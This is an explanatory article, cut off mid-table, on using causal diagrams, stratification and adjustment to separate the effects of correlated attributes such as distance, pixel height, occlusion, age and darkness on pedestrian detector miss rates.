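# Finding which attribute causes a pedestrian detector to miss people when the attributes are correlated

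## Why a missed pedestrian has several candidate causes

A pedestrian detector is a program that finds people in camera images. Driver-assistance systems and automated vehicles use one to brake for people in the road. Most current detectors are neural networks trained on many thousands of street images in which human annotators have drawn a box around each person. Every detector misses some people, and the people it misses are often small in the image, far from the car, poorly lit and half hidden behind a parked van all at once. Properties like these, which people can name and annotators can record, are called attributes. Any one of them could explain the misses, but they occur together so often that counting misses cannot separate their effects. Separating them is a problem of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what would happen if somebody changed one thing and left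 everything else the same.

### What counts as a miss

Given an image, a detector returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. An evaluation program compares these boxes with the ones the annotators drew. It computes intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together, and normally counts a match when the value is above 0.5. If an annotator's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, a detected box of the same size that sits 10 pixels too far to the left has an overlap of 0.6 and passes. At 14 pixels the overlap falls to 0.48 and the box fails, although most people would agree that the detector had found the pedestrian. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), which introduced a large benchmark of European street images, justifies the 0.5 threshold by noting that human bodies are far from rigid.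 *Pedestrian Detection* (Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, 2011), an evaluation of sixteen detectors whose protocol later benchmarks built on, found that results hardly changed for thresholds below about 0.6 and worsened quickly above it.

The program matches detected boxes to annotated pedestrians, starting with the highest-scoring box and allowing each pedestrian at most one match. An unmatched pedestrian is a miss, or false negative, and an unmatched box is a false positive. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of annotated pedestrians.

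Before the matching, an engineer also picks a confidence threshold, and the program discards every box that scores below it. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Cascade R-CNN, a 2018 design and the best of the eight, missed 1.2% of them with the threshold at 0 and 10.8% with the threshold at 0.75. For ALFNet, another 2018 design, the same change raised the miss rate from 7.2% to 60.6%. For Cascade R-CNN, it also widened the gap in miss rate between pedestrians whose right knee was hidden and those whose right knee was visible, from 1.6 to 12.6 percentage points. But a low threshold lets through boxes around bins and signposts, and a car that brakes for those is a hazard too. Any statement about what makes a detector miss people therefore holds for a given detector at a given threshold.

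It also holds only for the people the test counts. Dollár and colleagues' annotators had trouble identifying pedestrians less than 30 pixels tall, and the evaluation ignored anybody under 20. The popular "reasonable" test subset keeps only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with at least 65% of the body in view. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) object in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* that this rule can leave out a person standing directly in front of the car. The rule also complicates causal analysis because it selects people by size and occlusion, two of the attributes whose influence one would like to measure.

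### Slices and systematic weaknesses

An overall miss rate doesn't show which kinds of pedestrians a detector misses, so engineers measure the rate within slices. A slice is the subset of test pedestrians who share specified attribute values, such as everyone in dark clothing with less than half the body in view. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) give each pedestrian an error of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so a slice's error rate is the fraction of its pedestrians that the detector misses. A systematic weakness is a slice whose error rate is clearly above the average for the whole test set, which in most of their experiments meant at least one and a half times the average.

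This definition needs the attribute values because without them, somebody could put all the missed pedestrians into one group and learn nothing from its 100% error rate. A description in words tells engineers what kind of person to look for. Gannamaneni and colleagues searched the results of Faster R-CNN, a 2015 detector design, on the American driving dataset BDD100k. The worst of the five top-ranked slices contained 14% of the pedestrians and had an error rate of about 22%, compared with an average of about 6%. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour appeared repeatedly in the descriptions of the weak slices.

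That result does not establish that dark clothing causes misses. A slice description shows where misses are concentrated, but the cause may be a property that the description leaves out. Before their search, Gannamaneni and colleagues removed small pedestrians from the data, partly because small size, which comes with distance or occlusion, can be so strongly related to errors that it would have hidden the other attributes. They also concede that, for small slices, their method may confuse correlation with causation.

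### Pixel height, body height and distance

Size deserves a closer look because it ties several attributes together by plain geometry. In the simplest model of a camera,

pixel height = focal length × body height / distance,

where the focal length is expressed in pixels (the focal length of the lens divided by the width of one pixel on the sensor). The camera that Dollár and colleagues used had a 7.5 mm lens and pixels 7.5 micrometres wide, hence a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A person 1.8 m tall measured 80 pixels at 22.5 m and 30 pixels at 60 m. At 55 km/h a car covers those distances in 1.5 and 4 seconds. On a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the relation gives these values:

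| Pedestrian | Body height | Distance | Pixel height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.75 m | 35 m | 100 |
| Child | 1.15 m | 23 m | 100 |
| Child | 1.15 m | 35 m | 66 |
| Adult | 1.75 m | 53 m | 66 |

Suppose a detector misses children more often than adults. At 35 m, children are a third fewer pixels tall than adults, and the detector may do no worse on them than on adults at 53 m, who have the same pixel height. If we instead compare children and adults who are both 100 pixels tall, the children are 12 m closer to the car, where the street around them looks different and the driver has less time to react. With a single camera, no comparison between children and adults can hold both distance and pixel height fixed, because any two of real height, distance and pixel height determine the third. An investigator has to choose which to let vary based on the question.

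Pixel height alone is not enough to tell a near child from a distant adult. *MonoLoco* (Bertoni, Kreiss and Alahi, 2019) calculates the error when a program estimates distance from a single image by assuming that everybody has the same height. European men average 178 cm and women 165 cm, with a standard deviation of about 7 cm in each group, so the error for most adults is modest. Seven centimetres is 4% of 1.75 m, which gives an error of 1.4 m at a distance of 35 m. The program would place the child in the table at 35 m instead of 23 m, an error of 12 m. In recorded data without distance measurements from a laser scanner or a second camera, an attribute named "distance" may be calculated from pixel height with a conversion factor, in which case every child will appear too far away.

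Pixel heights from different cameras also can't be compared directly. Feifel and colleagues estimate that a person 1.7 m tall and 22 m away would be roughly 190 pixels tall on the camera used for Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes. At the same distance, that person would be about 77 pixels tall on Dollár and colleagues' camera.

### Attributes that travel together

Distance is also correlated with occlusion. The farther away a person is, the more room there is for a parked car, a lamp post or another pedestrian to stand in between. *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) measured this on KITTI, a dataset from German roads, where occluded pedestrians were on average 16.9 m away and fully visible ones 13.2 m. The paper's detector, a version of YOLOv8, missed 27% of the largely occluded pedestrians and 3% of the fully visible ones. These figures don't show how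 much of the difference in miss rate comes from the hidden body parts and how much from the extra distance.

Occlusion also depends on body height. Most objects that hide people stand on the ground, and Dollár and colleagues found that they usually cover the feet and legs first. A car bonnet 0.9 m high hides about half of the adult in the table and nearly four fifths of the child when it is directly in front of them. Children are therefore both shorter in the image and less visible, so a high miss rate for them could come from either property or from a shortage of children in the training images.

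How annotators draw boxes determines whether an occluded person also counts as small. The boxes in KITTI and in Dollár and colleagues' dataset span the whole body, including an estimate of the hidden part, so pixel height and visible share (the fraction of the body that nothing hides) are separate quantities. If annotators boxed only the visible part, a man behind a hedge would get a box as tall as his head and shoulders, and occlusion would look like small size.

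Night also changes several things at once. Less light reaches the sensor, and the camera compensates with a longer exposure, which blurs moving people, or with stronger amplification, which makes random noise more visible. A dark coat in front of a dark wall loses most of its contrast. The recordings may come from different places too. For example, a test fleet might film shopping streets during the day and main roads after dark. The pedestrians filmed at night would then be farther away, on roads with different backgrounds and faster traffic, so comparing day and night miss rates would mix the effects of light and route.

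Another experiment by Onyenweaku and colleagues shows how much a change of place can matter. Their detector trained on KITTI fell from an average precision (a summary of detection quality with a maximum of 1) of 0.88 on KITTI to 0.45 on 350 frames from streets in Lagos, while one trained on CityPersons, a set of European city images, reached 0.74 on the same frames. KITTI and CityPersons differ in size, crowding, geography, camera and annotation rules, so, as Onyenweaku and colleagues say, the experiment shows only which detector transferred better to Lagos.

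Attribute labels can be wrong under the same conditions that cause the detector to miss people. Gannamaneni and colleagues had no human labels for most attributes, so they generated them with CLIP, a neural network that matches images with text descriptions. Earlier work had found CLIP less accurate on street pedestrians than on portrait photographs, probably in part because of poor light and heavy occlusion. CLIP is therefore more likely to mislabel the clothing colour of people whom the detector also tends to miss.

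### Confounders, mediators and interventions

Three terms from causal inference make it possible to talk about this tangle precisely.

A confounder is something that influences both the attribute under study and the chance of a miss. Distance confounds occlusion because distant pedestrians are more likely to be partly hidden and also appear smaller in the image, which makes them easier to miss. Suppose a detector misses 5% of near pedestrians and 25% of far ones, and occlusion makes no difference. If 20% of the visible pedestrians and 70% of the occluded ones are far away, the detector misses 9% of the visible group and 19% of the occluded group, a ten-point gap that comes entirely from distance.

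A mediator is something through which an attribute has its effect. Distance causes much of its harm by reducing pixel height, so pixel height is a mediator for distance. Contrast and noise are mediators for night, because night has its effect partly through them. The route of the test fleet is a confounder, because the fleet's schedule determined both the route and the hour, and darkness did not cause the change of road.

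An attribute's role depends on which effect is being studied. Distance confounds the effect of occlusion, but occlusion is one of the mediators of the effect of distance, because moving a person farther away puts more objects between them and the camera. Causal diagrams, which draw every influence as an arrow, help keep these roles apart.

An intervention sets an attribute to a chosen value, while an observation records it as it occurs. An engineer who selects all recorded pedestrians at 35 m also gets whatever comes with that distance in the recordings, including the hedges and the faster roads. If she asks an actor on a closed test track to walk from 20 m to 35 m, directly away from the camera and under the same lamps, the actor's clothes, the light and the road stay the same. Pixel height still falls, because it depends on distance. An intervention removes the link between the attribute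 and its confounders but leaves the mediators in place.

### Why the cause matters

Engineers who know only that a slice is weak must choose among several remedies, each suited to a different cause. Gannamaneni and colleagues suggest retraining with more examples from the weak slice or giving the existing examples more weight. This makes sense if the images contain enough information and the training data had too few such people, as may be the case with children. It is less likely to help if the person is only 20 pixels tall in a noisy image.

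In that case the operator can restrict where and how the vehicle drives. Safety engineers call the permitted roads, speeds, light and weather its operational design domain. Lower speed can help with distance in particular. Feifel and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 30 km/h on a rather slippery road needs to detect a pedestrian at about 22 m to stop in time. With their formula and other values unchanged, a car at 50 km/h needs about 45 m. On the camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall measures about 155 pixels at 22 m and 76 at 45 m, so at the lower speed the person appears about twice as tall at the distance where the detector has to succeed. Driving slower helps much less when somebody steps out from behind a van.

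Changing the sensor is the most expensive remedy and the most specific. A lens with twice the focal length doubles each pedestrian's height in pixels but narrows the view. A thermal camera, which registers body heat, helps in the dark. Neither can show a person who is completely hidden behind a van.

A wrong diagnosis can lead to money being spent on the wrong fix. If the test fleet's night misses are caused by long distances on main roads, thousands of extra night images from shopping streets will do little to reduce them. Even identifying the right attribute does not guarantee a remedy that works. Onyenweaku and colleagues tried three standard responses to occlusion: training on images with parts of people masked out, adding estimated depth as an input, and using an attention mechanism meant to favour the visible parts of the body. Masking improved average precision on KITTI's hard cases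 by 0.041 over three training runs but brought no gain on CityPersons. None of the three improved detection outside the data the detector was trained on, though some configurations were run only once.

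## Stating the causal question before measuring

Researchers must decide how the attributes influence one another before they can use miss rates to identify which one causes the misses. Pixel height, for example, may be a rival explanation for another attribute's effect or the means by which that effect comes about, and the same results support a different conclusion in each case. Causal diagrams are the standard way to write down such assumptions, so that colleagues can dispute them before anyone sees the results.

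### A causal diagram of a miss

A causal diagram consists of names joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means that changing A while leaving everything else alone would change B for at least some pedestrians. The diagram is easiest to draw backwards from the miss. The detector receives only pixels, so the arrows into the miss start from properties of the image, and each of those properties has causes in the street.

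| Arrow | Reason for drawing it |
|---|---|
| pixel height, visible share, contrast, noise, blur → miss | these make up the image that the detector receives |
| distance → pixel height | a person twice as far away is half as tall in the image |
| body height → pixel height | at equal distance a child is shorter in the image than an adult |
| occluders → visible share | a parked van hides part of the body |
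| distance → occluders | more objects fit between the person and the camera |
| body height → visible share | a car bonnet hides more of a child |
| light → contrast, noise, blur | the camera compensates for darkness with amplification or longer exposure |
| age → body height, proportions, posture | children are shorter, have relatively larger heads and run about more |
| proportions, posture → miss | the detector may have learned mostly from upright adults |
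| place and time of recording → distance, occluders, light, age | the route and the hour determine who is in the street and how it looks |

Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption than drawing one. The table has no direct arrow from distance to a miss, which means assuming that distance affects misses only by changing the image. It also has no arrow from distance to light, which is reasonable by day. At night, headlights illuminate near people better than distant ones, so a diagram for night driving needs that arrow.

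Place and time deserve the most care because they affect almost every other variable in the causal diagram, including the number of children in the street. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a study of object detectors for automated vehicles, reports that weather severity, pedestrians' closeness to the vehicle and the mix of demographic groups in the scene all affected detection, and that earlier work had overlooked these factors.

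The detector's training data determine how strong the arrows in the causal graph are. If the training images contain few children, the arrow from a child's proportions to a miss is stronger. The training data are not a variable in the graph, because the test uses the same detector for every pedestrian.

### What happens when an investigator holds something fixed

Holding a variable fixed means comparing only pedestrians with the same value for it. Whether this helps depends on how the variable is causally related to the attribute and the miss.

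An attribute in the middle of a causal chain, as pixel height is in distance → pixel height → miss, is a mediator, and holding it fixed removes part of the earlier cause's effect. Someone who measures the harm night does by comparing only day and night images of equal contrast, noise and blur will find almost none, because this keeps only the few night images that look like day.

If the variable is a common cause, it is a confounder and should be held fixed. For example, the hour of recording influences both the light and the number of children in the street. Without a correction for the hour, the comparison is biased in favor of children, because the fleet usually filmed them in daylight.

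The third position, that of a common consequence or collider, is easy to overlook. Pixel height is a collider because body height and distance both have arrows into it. In the street, people's body height may be unrelated to their distance from the camera. But among people exactly 100 pixels tall on one camera, body height determines distance, since the shorter ones must be nearer. Fixing a common consequence has created an association between its causes.

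Pixel height is therefore both a mediator of the effect of age and a collider between body height and distance. An investigator who holds it constant must also hold constant everything else that distance influences, which in the table means visible share and, at night, the light on the person. If the diagram is right, distance then has no remaining way to affect whether the detector misses someone. But if backgrounds near the car differ from those farther away in a way that affects the detector, part of that effect will be mistaken for an effect of age.

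### Missed for being children, or for being small?

The question "does the detector miss children more often?" can refer to two different effects. The total effect of being a child is the change in miss rate if a child stood where an adult stands, at the same distance, on the same street and in the same light. It includes the effects of the child being shorter in the image and of the car bonnets that may hide more of the child's body. The direct effect is the change that remains when pixel height and the visible share of the body are held fixed. It comes from children's proportions, posture and clothing, and from the detector's limited training on these features.

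Invented numbers show how the two relate. Take fully visible people at 35 m on a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, where an adult measures 100 pixels and a child 66. Let m(age, pixel height) be the miss rate, with

- m(adult, 100) = 4% and m(adult, 66) = 10%,
- m(child, 100) = 5% and m(child, 66) = 13%.

The total effect is m(child, 66) − m(adult, 100), or 9 percentage points. The direct effect is 1 point at 100 pixels (5 − 4) and 3 points at 66 pixels (13 − 10). Small size therefore accounts for 8 of the 9 points if we compare the age groups at 100 pixels, and for 6 if we compare them at 66. The split varies because age and pixel height interact, and small size raises the miss rate more for children than for adults. Anyone who reports a direct effect should state the value at which they held the mediator.

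A parent or a regulator mostly needs the total effect, because a missed child is in the same danger whether or not the detector would also have missed a very short adult. An engineer deciding whether to collect more images of children needs the direct effect.

In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandao (2019) found that all 24 of the best-performing methods he tested had higher miss rates for children than for adults. He suggested that children are rare in the training images, partly because they are in school during working hours, that their boxes are small, and that they run, play and bend down more than adults do. Only the small boxes act through pixel height, so the other two reasons would leave a gap between children and adults of the same pixel height.

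### What a comparison of children with adults measured

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison of this kind with separate labels for age. Two annotators labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children in images from CityPersons, BDD100k and the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, including only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion. Li and colleagues then tested eight detectors from 2015 to 2021 (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN, Cascade R-CNN, ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet). On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults, a gap of 20.1 points. The gap ranged from 12.7 points for CSP to 30.0 for RetinaNet, and it was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

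The comparison lets children be smaller than adults, so it is closer to the total effect than to the direct effect. It is still not the total effect, because Li and colleagues did not hold distance, place or hour fixed. Their day and night figures show that the hour matters. The average gap was 22.5 points by day and 25.5 at night, both larger than the overall 20.1. The averages imply that about 26% of the adults but 12% of the children appear in night images, where every group has a higher miss rate. If the adults had the children's share of night images, their miss rate would fall to about 21% and the gap would grow to nearly 23 points.

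Li and colleagues suggest small size as the reason for the gap between children and adults. They show that the boxes of children, and the boxes of people the detectors missed, never exceed 400 pixels in height and 200 in width. This shows only that both groups tend to be small. They did not compare children with adults of the same pixel height, which is necessary to find out how much of the gap size explains. To check whether the shortage of children mattered, they discarded up to 80% of the adults at random, and the gap remained. This check could not have revealed an effect of size, because a random fifth of the adults has about the same mix of pixel heights as all of them. It also could not show whether the shortage of children in the training data mattered, because it removed adults only from the test data.

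Some newer work does control for size, though for other attributes. In a 2025 study of posture, Khoshkdahan and colleagues split pedestrians at a height of 110 pixels and repeated every comparison on the taller half. This controls for height only coarsely, because the taller half still ranges from 110 pixels to people who fill much of the image. In *Auditing Demographic Bias in Facial Landmark Detection for Fair Human-Robot Interaction*, Parte, Valle and colleagues (2026) studied programs that locate points such as eye corners in pictures of faces. After they accounted for head pose and face resolution, the gaps between genders and races disappeared, but errors remained higher for older people. Although the study was of faces rather than pedestrians, it shows that controlling for factors such as image size can remove one gap and leave another, so we can't assume either outcome for children.

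Repeating the child comparison on current detectors is hard because few datasets record age. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), which describes a traffic-signal system for vulnerable pedestrians, names only one public dataset, BGVP, that labels children, elderly people and wheelchair users together. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), on detecting young pedestrians with thermal cameras, also notes that the traditional datasets lack age labels and often fail to represent young people.

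### Which variables to hold fixed

For the effect of age, the diagram leads to these choices:

| Variable | Total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Place and hour of recording | hold fixed | hold fixed |
| Light | hold fixed | hold fixed |
| Distance | hold fixed | let vary |
| Pixel height | let vary | hold fixed |
| Visible share | let vary | hold fixed |
| Detector's confidence score | never hold fixed | never hold fixed |

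Comparing children and adults with equal confidence scores mostly removes the difference the investigator set out to measure, because the same image properties produce both the score and the miss. The table includes the score because it is in every results file and looks like a useful control.

These choices apply only to age. An attribute's role depends on the effect under study, so no list of control variables suits every attribute, and controlling for everything the dataset records is not a cautious default.

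### Selection

Choosing whom to include in a test also holds something fixed, before any analysis starts. Annotators make the first selection. Suppose a street contains 100 large and 100 small figures in good light, and the same numbers in the dark. A detector misses 10% of the large figures and 50% of the small ones regardless of light, so the miss rate is 30% in both conditions. If the annotators overlook 80 of the small, dark figures, the labelled people in the dark are 100 large and 20 small. The detector misses 20 of these 120, or 17%, so darkness appears to lower the miss rate. This happens because size and light both affect whether a person is labelled, and the test holds labelling fixed by including only labelled people.

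Better labelling can fix much of this. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) describes a re-annotation of KITTI images that added people missing from the original labels. An audit of 200 randomly selected images found only two pedestrians missing from the new labels, out of 379.

Benchmarks also select people by setting a minimum pixel height. On the camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the usual limit of 50 pixels keeps adults of 1.75 m out to 70 m but children of 1.15 m only to 46 m. Between those distances, the test contains adults but no children of that height. The remaining children are nearer to the car, which hides some of the harm caused by their size and biases a comparison like the one by Li and colleagues towards underestimating the gap. The limit can exclude many people. According to *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a thermal driving dataset, more than 35%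 of the annotated people in two thermal datasets are 29 pixels tall or less. The paper puts the smallest child-sized figure that an emergency braking system must detect at 16.5 pixels on one sensor and 23.3 on another.

The most damaging way to select data is by the outcome itself. In *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) examined a network that marks the pixels belonging to pedestrians in simulated streets, and scored each person by the overlap between the marked and the true area. They dropped every complete miss, meaning everybody with an overlap of zero. They also dropped people beyond a set distance, because they considered detecting them a matter of chance, and people whose boxes were larger than 100,000 pixels, as rare outliers. A box that large, for example 500 pixels tall and 200 wide, belongs to somebody close to the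 camera.

Leaving out complete misses can reverse a comparison. Suppose a network finds half the people in dark coats with an overlap of 0.6 and misses the other half, while it finds everyone in a light coat with an overlap of 0.5. Averaged over all people, the overlap is 0.3 for dark coats and 0.5 for light ones. Without the complete misses, the average for dark coats rises to 0.6, so they look easier to detect than light ones.

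Onyenweaku and colleagues measured a milder version of this on real images. They built a score that flags occluded pedestrians by comparing two estimates of their distance. For heavy occlusion, the score's AUC (the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen occluded pedestrian as more occluded than a visible one) was 0.909 among the people the detector had found, and 0.888 when they included the people it had missed. Their detector misses heavily occluded people far more often than visible ones, so the detected group contains the easier cases of occlusion. A study of misses should therefore start from the list of labelled people, never from the list of detections.

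### Overlap

Holding variables fixed means comparing pedestrians within strata, which are groups with similar values of those variables. Overlap means that every stratum contains people both with and without the attribute under study. If a stratum lacks either, the data cannot show the attribute's effect there, and any estimate for it is an extrapolation.

Sometimes overlap exists but is thin. In the data of Onyenweaku and colleagues, the band from 5 to 10 m holds 137 visible pedestrians and only 10 heavily occluded ones. Thin overlap also explains why three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors tested by Li and colleagues no longer showed a significant age gap in the rain. The average gap over all eight detectors hardly changed, from 21.3 points in dry weather to 21.6 in rain. Every published miss rate for children in the rain is a multiple of 5%, which fits a group of only 20 children.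 In a group that small, a 20-point gap can be statistically insignificant, so the loss of significance is weak evidence that rain makes detectors fairer.

In other cases, the dataset lacks some values of an attribute. Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, analysed six detectors on nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, and found that weather had little influence on performance. They point out that the test images never had visibility below 6.3 km or rain above 3.4 mm per hour, so the data included no fog or heavy rain. Weather also stays constant within each 20-second scene, so the roughly 6,000 sampled moments, which come from 150 scenes, provide at most 150 independent observations of weather.

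More recordings would fix both problems, but they cannot help with distance, body height and pixel height, because on one camera any two of these determine the third. In logarithms, the relation is

log pixel height = log focal length + log body height − log distance.

A formula for the miss rate could still include all three, with weights a for log body height, b for log distance and g for log pixel height. For any number c, the weights a − c, b + c and g + c give the same predictions once the constant term is adjusted. The data cannot show which of these sets of weights is right, so the effect that the formula assigns to pixel height is arbitrary. Adding a second camera with a different focal length resolves the ambiguity. Enlarging or shrinking the image does too, but it also changes the sharpness.

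The easiest safeguard is to count, before computing any miss rate, how many people with and without the attribute fall into each stratum. If a stratum is missing one of these groups, the investigator can use wider strata, collect more data, or restrict the question to strata that contain both.

### Writing the question down

Four entries are enough to specify a causal question: the attribute, the two values to compare, what stays fixed, and the population. Here are the entries for the two questions about children, using a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels.

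| Entry | Total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | age group | age group |
| Values compared | child, adult | child, adult |
| Held fixed | distance, light, place, hour | pixel height, visible share, light, place, hour |
| Population | everybody within 45 m of the car on city streets by day, occluded or not | everybody 60 to 150 pixels tall on the same streets by day |

The population for the total effect is limited by distance rather than pixel height because age affects how many pixels tall a person is but not how far away they stand. At 45 m, a 1.15 m child is still 51 pixels tall. The detector and its confidence threshold should be stated with the population, since a different threshold can change the answer. The full question for the total effect is: among people within 45 m of the car on city streets by day, how much more often would this detector, at this threshold,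 miss a child than an adult at the same distance, place and hour, and in the same light?

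## Comparing miss rates within groups of similar pedestrians

An investigator with recorded data can answer such a question by sorting pedestrians into groups of similar people, comparing the miss rates of those with and without the attribute in each group, and averaging the differences. Many published studies only plot detection against one attribute at a time. These plots are a reasonable start because they show which attributes deserve a closer look.

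### One attribute at a time

In *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) examined 21 factors. Some describe the pixels, such as brightness and contrast. Others describe geometry, such as the height of a person's box and how much other people's boxes overlap it. The rest come from annotations and include distance, fog, the wetness of the road and the fraction of the body that is hidden. Four factors were new, including boundary edge strength, which measures how sharply a person's outline stands out from the background. It is low for someone in a black jacket in front of a dark building.

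The team trained six networks (Faster R-CNN, FCOS, RetinaNet, SSD300, Mask R-CNN and Keypoint R-CNN) on more than 200,000 computer-generated samples from a German research project, KI-Absicherung. They also trained all but Keypoint R-CNN on CityPersons, which gave them about 3,500 real samples. For each factor they plotted recall, which is 1 minus the miss rate, and calculated a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together.

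A factor counted as limiting performance if recall varied strongly with it and the variation did not simply follow how often each value occurred in the data, since a network may do badly on values it has rarely seen. Nine factors met both conditions: occlusion, distance, box height, crowdedness, fog, road wetness, and three measures of edge strength (over the whole image, around the person's outline and in the background). Occlusion had the largest effect. Twelve factors failed, including brightness, contrast and time of day, but Bayzidi and colleagues advise against ruling these out until someone repeats the test with more balanced training data.

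Deciding which curves pass takes a good deal of judgement. Smajić, one of the paper's co-authors, studied the same 21 factors on the same two datasets for his master's thesis, *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors* (2022), but used his own safety metric and training procedure. He counted 16 factors as limiting, compared with nine in the paper. He ranked entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values inside a person's box are, among the four most harmful, although the paper had rejected it. He also counted time of day, which the paper had rejected too.

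A curve can't rank causes, even if everyone reads it the same way. Bayzidi and colleagues point out that when factors such as crowding and occlusion occur in the same image, nobody can tell which one harmed a detection. They therefore evaluate each factor over the whole dataset, which averages out the peculiarities of single images but leaves the correlation between attributes in place. If distant people are more often occluded throughout the dataset, the curve for occlusion includes some of the effect of distance, however many images are used.

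Some of the nine factors also overlap by construction. Box height depends on distance because of the camera's geometry, so finding both on the list is not evidence of two separate causes.

The size of a correlation coefficient is also a poor guide to an attribute's effect, because it depends on how common the attribute is. Suppose rain raises the miss rate from 10% to 20% and affects half of all pedestrians, while glare raises it from 15% to 55% but affects only one in a hundred. Glare adds 40 percentage points and rain only 10, yet the correlation with misses is 0.11 for glare and 0.14 for rain. The coefficient also depends on the range of values in the data. Bayzidi and colleagues left out everybody more than 50 m from the camera, which made the other factors easier to study but probably lowered the coefficient for distance.

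### The adjustment formula

In an invented example, a detector runs on a test set of 10,000 labelled people. People who measure at least 100 pixels in the image count as tall, and the rest count as short. The test fleet filmed shopping streets by day and main roads at night, so most of the people filmed at night are farther away and therefore short.

| | Tall figures | Share missed | Short figures | Share missed | Share missed overall |
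|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 4,800 | 5% | 1,200 | 40% | 12% |
| Night | 1,000 | 7% | 3,000 | 42% | 33.25% |

The detector misses 720 of the 6,000 people filmed by day and 1,330 of the 4,000 filmed at night, a gap of just over 21 percentage points. Within each group of people of similar size, however, the miss rate is only 2 points higher at night, so the raw gap overstates the effect of darkness.

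To turn the separate comparisons into one number, the investigator asks what each miss rate would have been if the day and night groups had contained the same mix of tall and short figures. The adjustment formula is

adjusted miss rate for a = Σ P(s) × m(a, s), summed over all strata s,

where a is a value of the attribute (here day or night), m(a, s) is the share of people with that value in stratum s whom the detector misses, and P(s) is the share of stratum s in a common population. If the common population is the whole test set, 58% of the figures are tall and 42% are short, which gives

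- day: 0.58 × 5% + 0.42 × 40% = 19.7%,
- night: 0.58 × 7% + 0.42 × 42% = 21.7%.

The gap shrinks from 21.25 points to 2. The raw rates come from the same sum, but weighted by each group's own mix of sizes, which is 80% tall by day and 25% tall at night. That difference in mix therefore accounts for 19.25 points of the raw gap, and other differences between day and night account for the remaining 2.

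The causal diagram determines whether those 2 points are the effect of darkness. Holding pixel height fixed makes sense here because the difference in height came from the route, and darkness doesn't make anybody shorter in the image. It would be a mistake in a study of distance, where pixel height is a mediator, because distance makes people shorter in the image. The formula also doesn't correct for anything the strata leave out. If main roads have fewer parked vans than shopping streets, the night group has less occlusion, and the 2 points understate the harm of darkness.

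We can use the same table to compare tall and short figures while holding light fixed. The detector misses 5.3% of all tall figures and 41.4% of all short ones, a raw gap of 36 points. Adjusting for day and night only reduces the gap to 35 points, because light has so little effect of its own that an uneven mix of day and night hardly matters. A variable distorts a comparison only if it is unevenly spread between the groups and also affects the outcome.

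In this example the gap is 2 points in both strata, so every choice of weights gives the same answer, which is unusual. If the detector missed 50% of the short figures at night instead of 42%, darkness would add 2 points for tall figures and 10 for short ones. Its average effect would be 5.4 points over the whole test set, 3.6 points with the day group's mix of tall and short figures, and 8 points with the night group's mix. Each average is correct for a different population. The 8-point average is the right one for estimating what better street lighting would do for the people filmed at night.

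If the 10,000 people count as independent observations, the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted gap of 2 points runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but other explanations remain possible.

### Differences inside a stratum

The short stratum in the example lumps together a figure of 30 pixels and one of 95. Splitting both strata in two might give these counts:

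| Pixel height | People by day | Missed by day | People at night | Missed at night | Share missed, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 49 | 600 | 360 | 1,650 | 990 | 60% |
| 50 to 99 | 600 | 120 | 1,350 | 270 | 20% |
| 100 to 149 | 800 | 80 | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 150 or more | 4,000 | 160 | 500 | 20 | 4% |

The totals match the earlier table, but the day and night miss rates are now equal in every row, so the adjusted gap is zero. In the short stratum, 50% of the pedestrians filmed by day were under 50 pixels, compared with 55% at night. This small difference produced a 2-point gap within the stratum. The difference was larger in the tall stratum, where only a sixth of the day pedestrians were under 150 pixels, compared with half at night.

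Wide bins therefore remove only part of the original distortion. What remains is usually in the same direction as the raw gap, because the group with more short figures overall tends to have shorter figures within each bin too. If a small adjusted gap keeps shrinking as the bins get narrower, size may account for all of it. The bins can vary in width. In the example, the miss rate falls from 60% to 20% between 25 and 100 pixels, so narrow bins matter there, whereas figures taller than 150 pixels can share a bin with little added distortion.

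### Distance bands on KITTI

Investigators can rarely keep halving the bins with real data, so they need a test of whether the bins are narrow enough. Onyenweaku and colleagues applied one when they checked their occlusion score, which multiplies a person's pixel height by the smallest depth that a neural network estimates inside the person's box. For a fully visible person, the product stays about the same at any distance because pixel height falls as depth rises. If a car stands in front of the person, the smallest depth is the car's, so the product drops.

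Occluded people in KITTI are on average farther away than visible ones, so a score that responded only to distance would have appeared to detect occlusion. The researchers sorted people into distance bands and calculated the AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) of both their score and the true distance within each band.

| Distance | Visible people | Heavily occluded people | AUC of the score | AUC of distance alone |
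|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 m | 137 | 10 | 0.917 | 0.594 |
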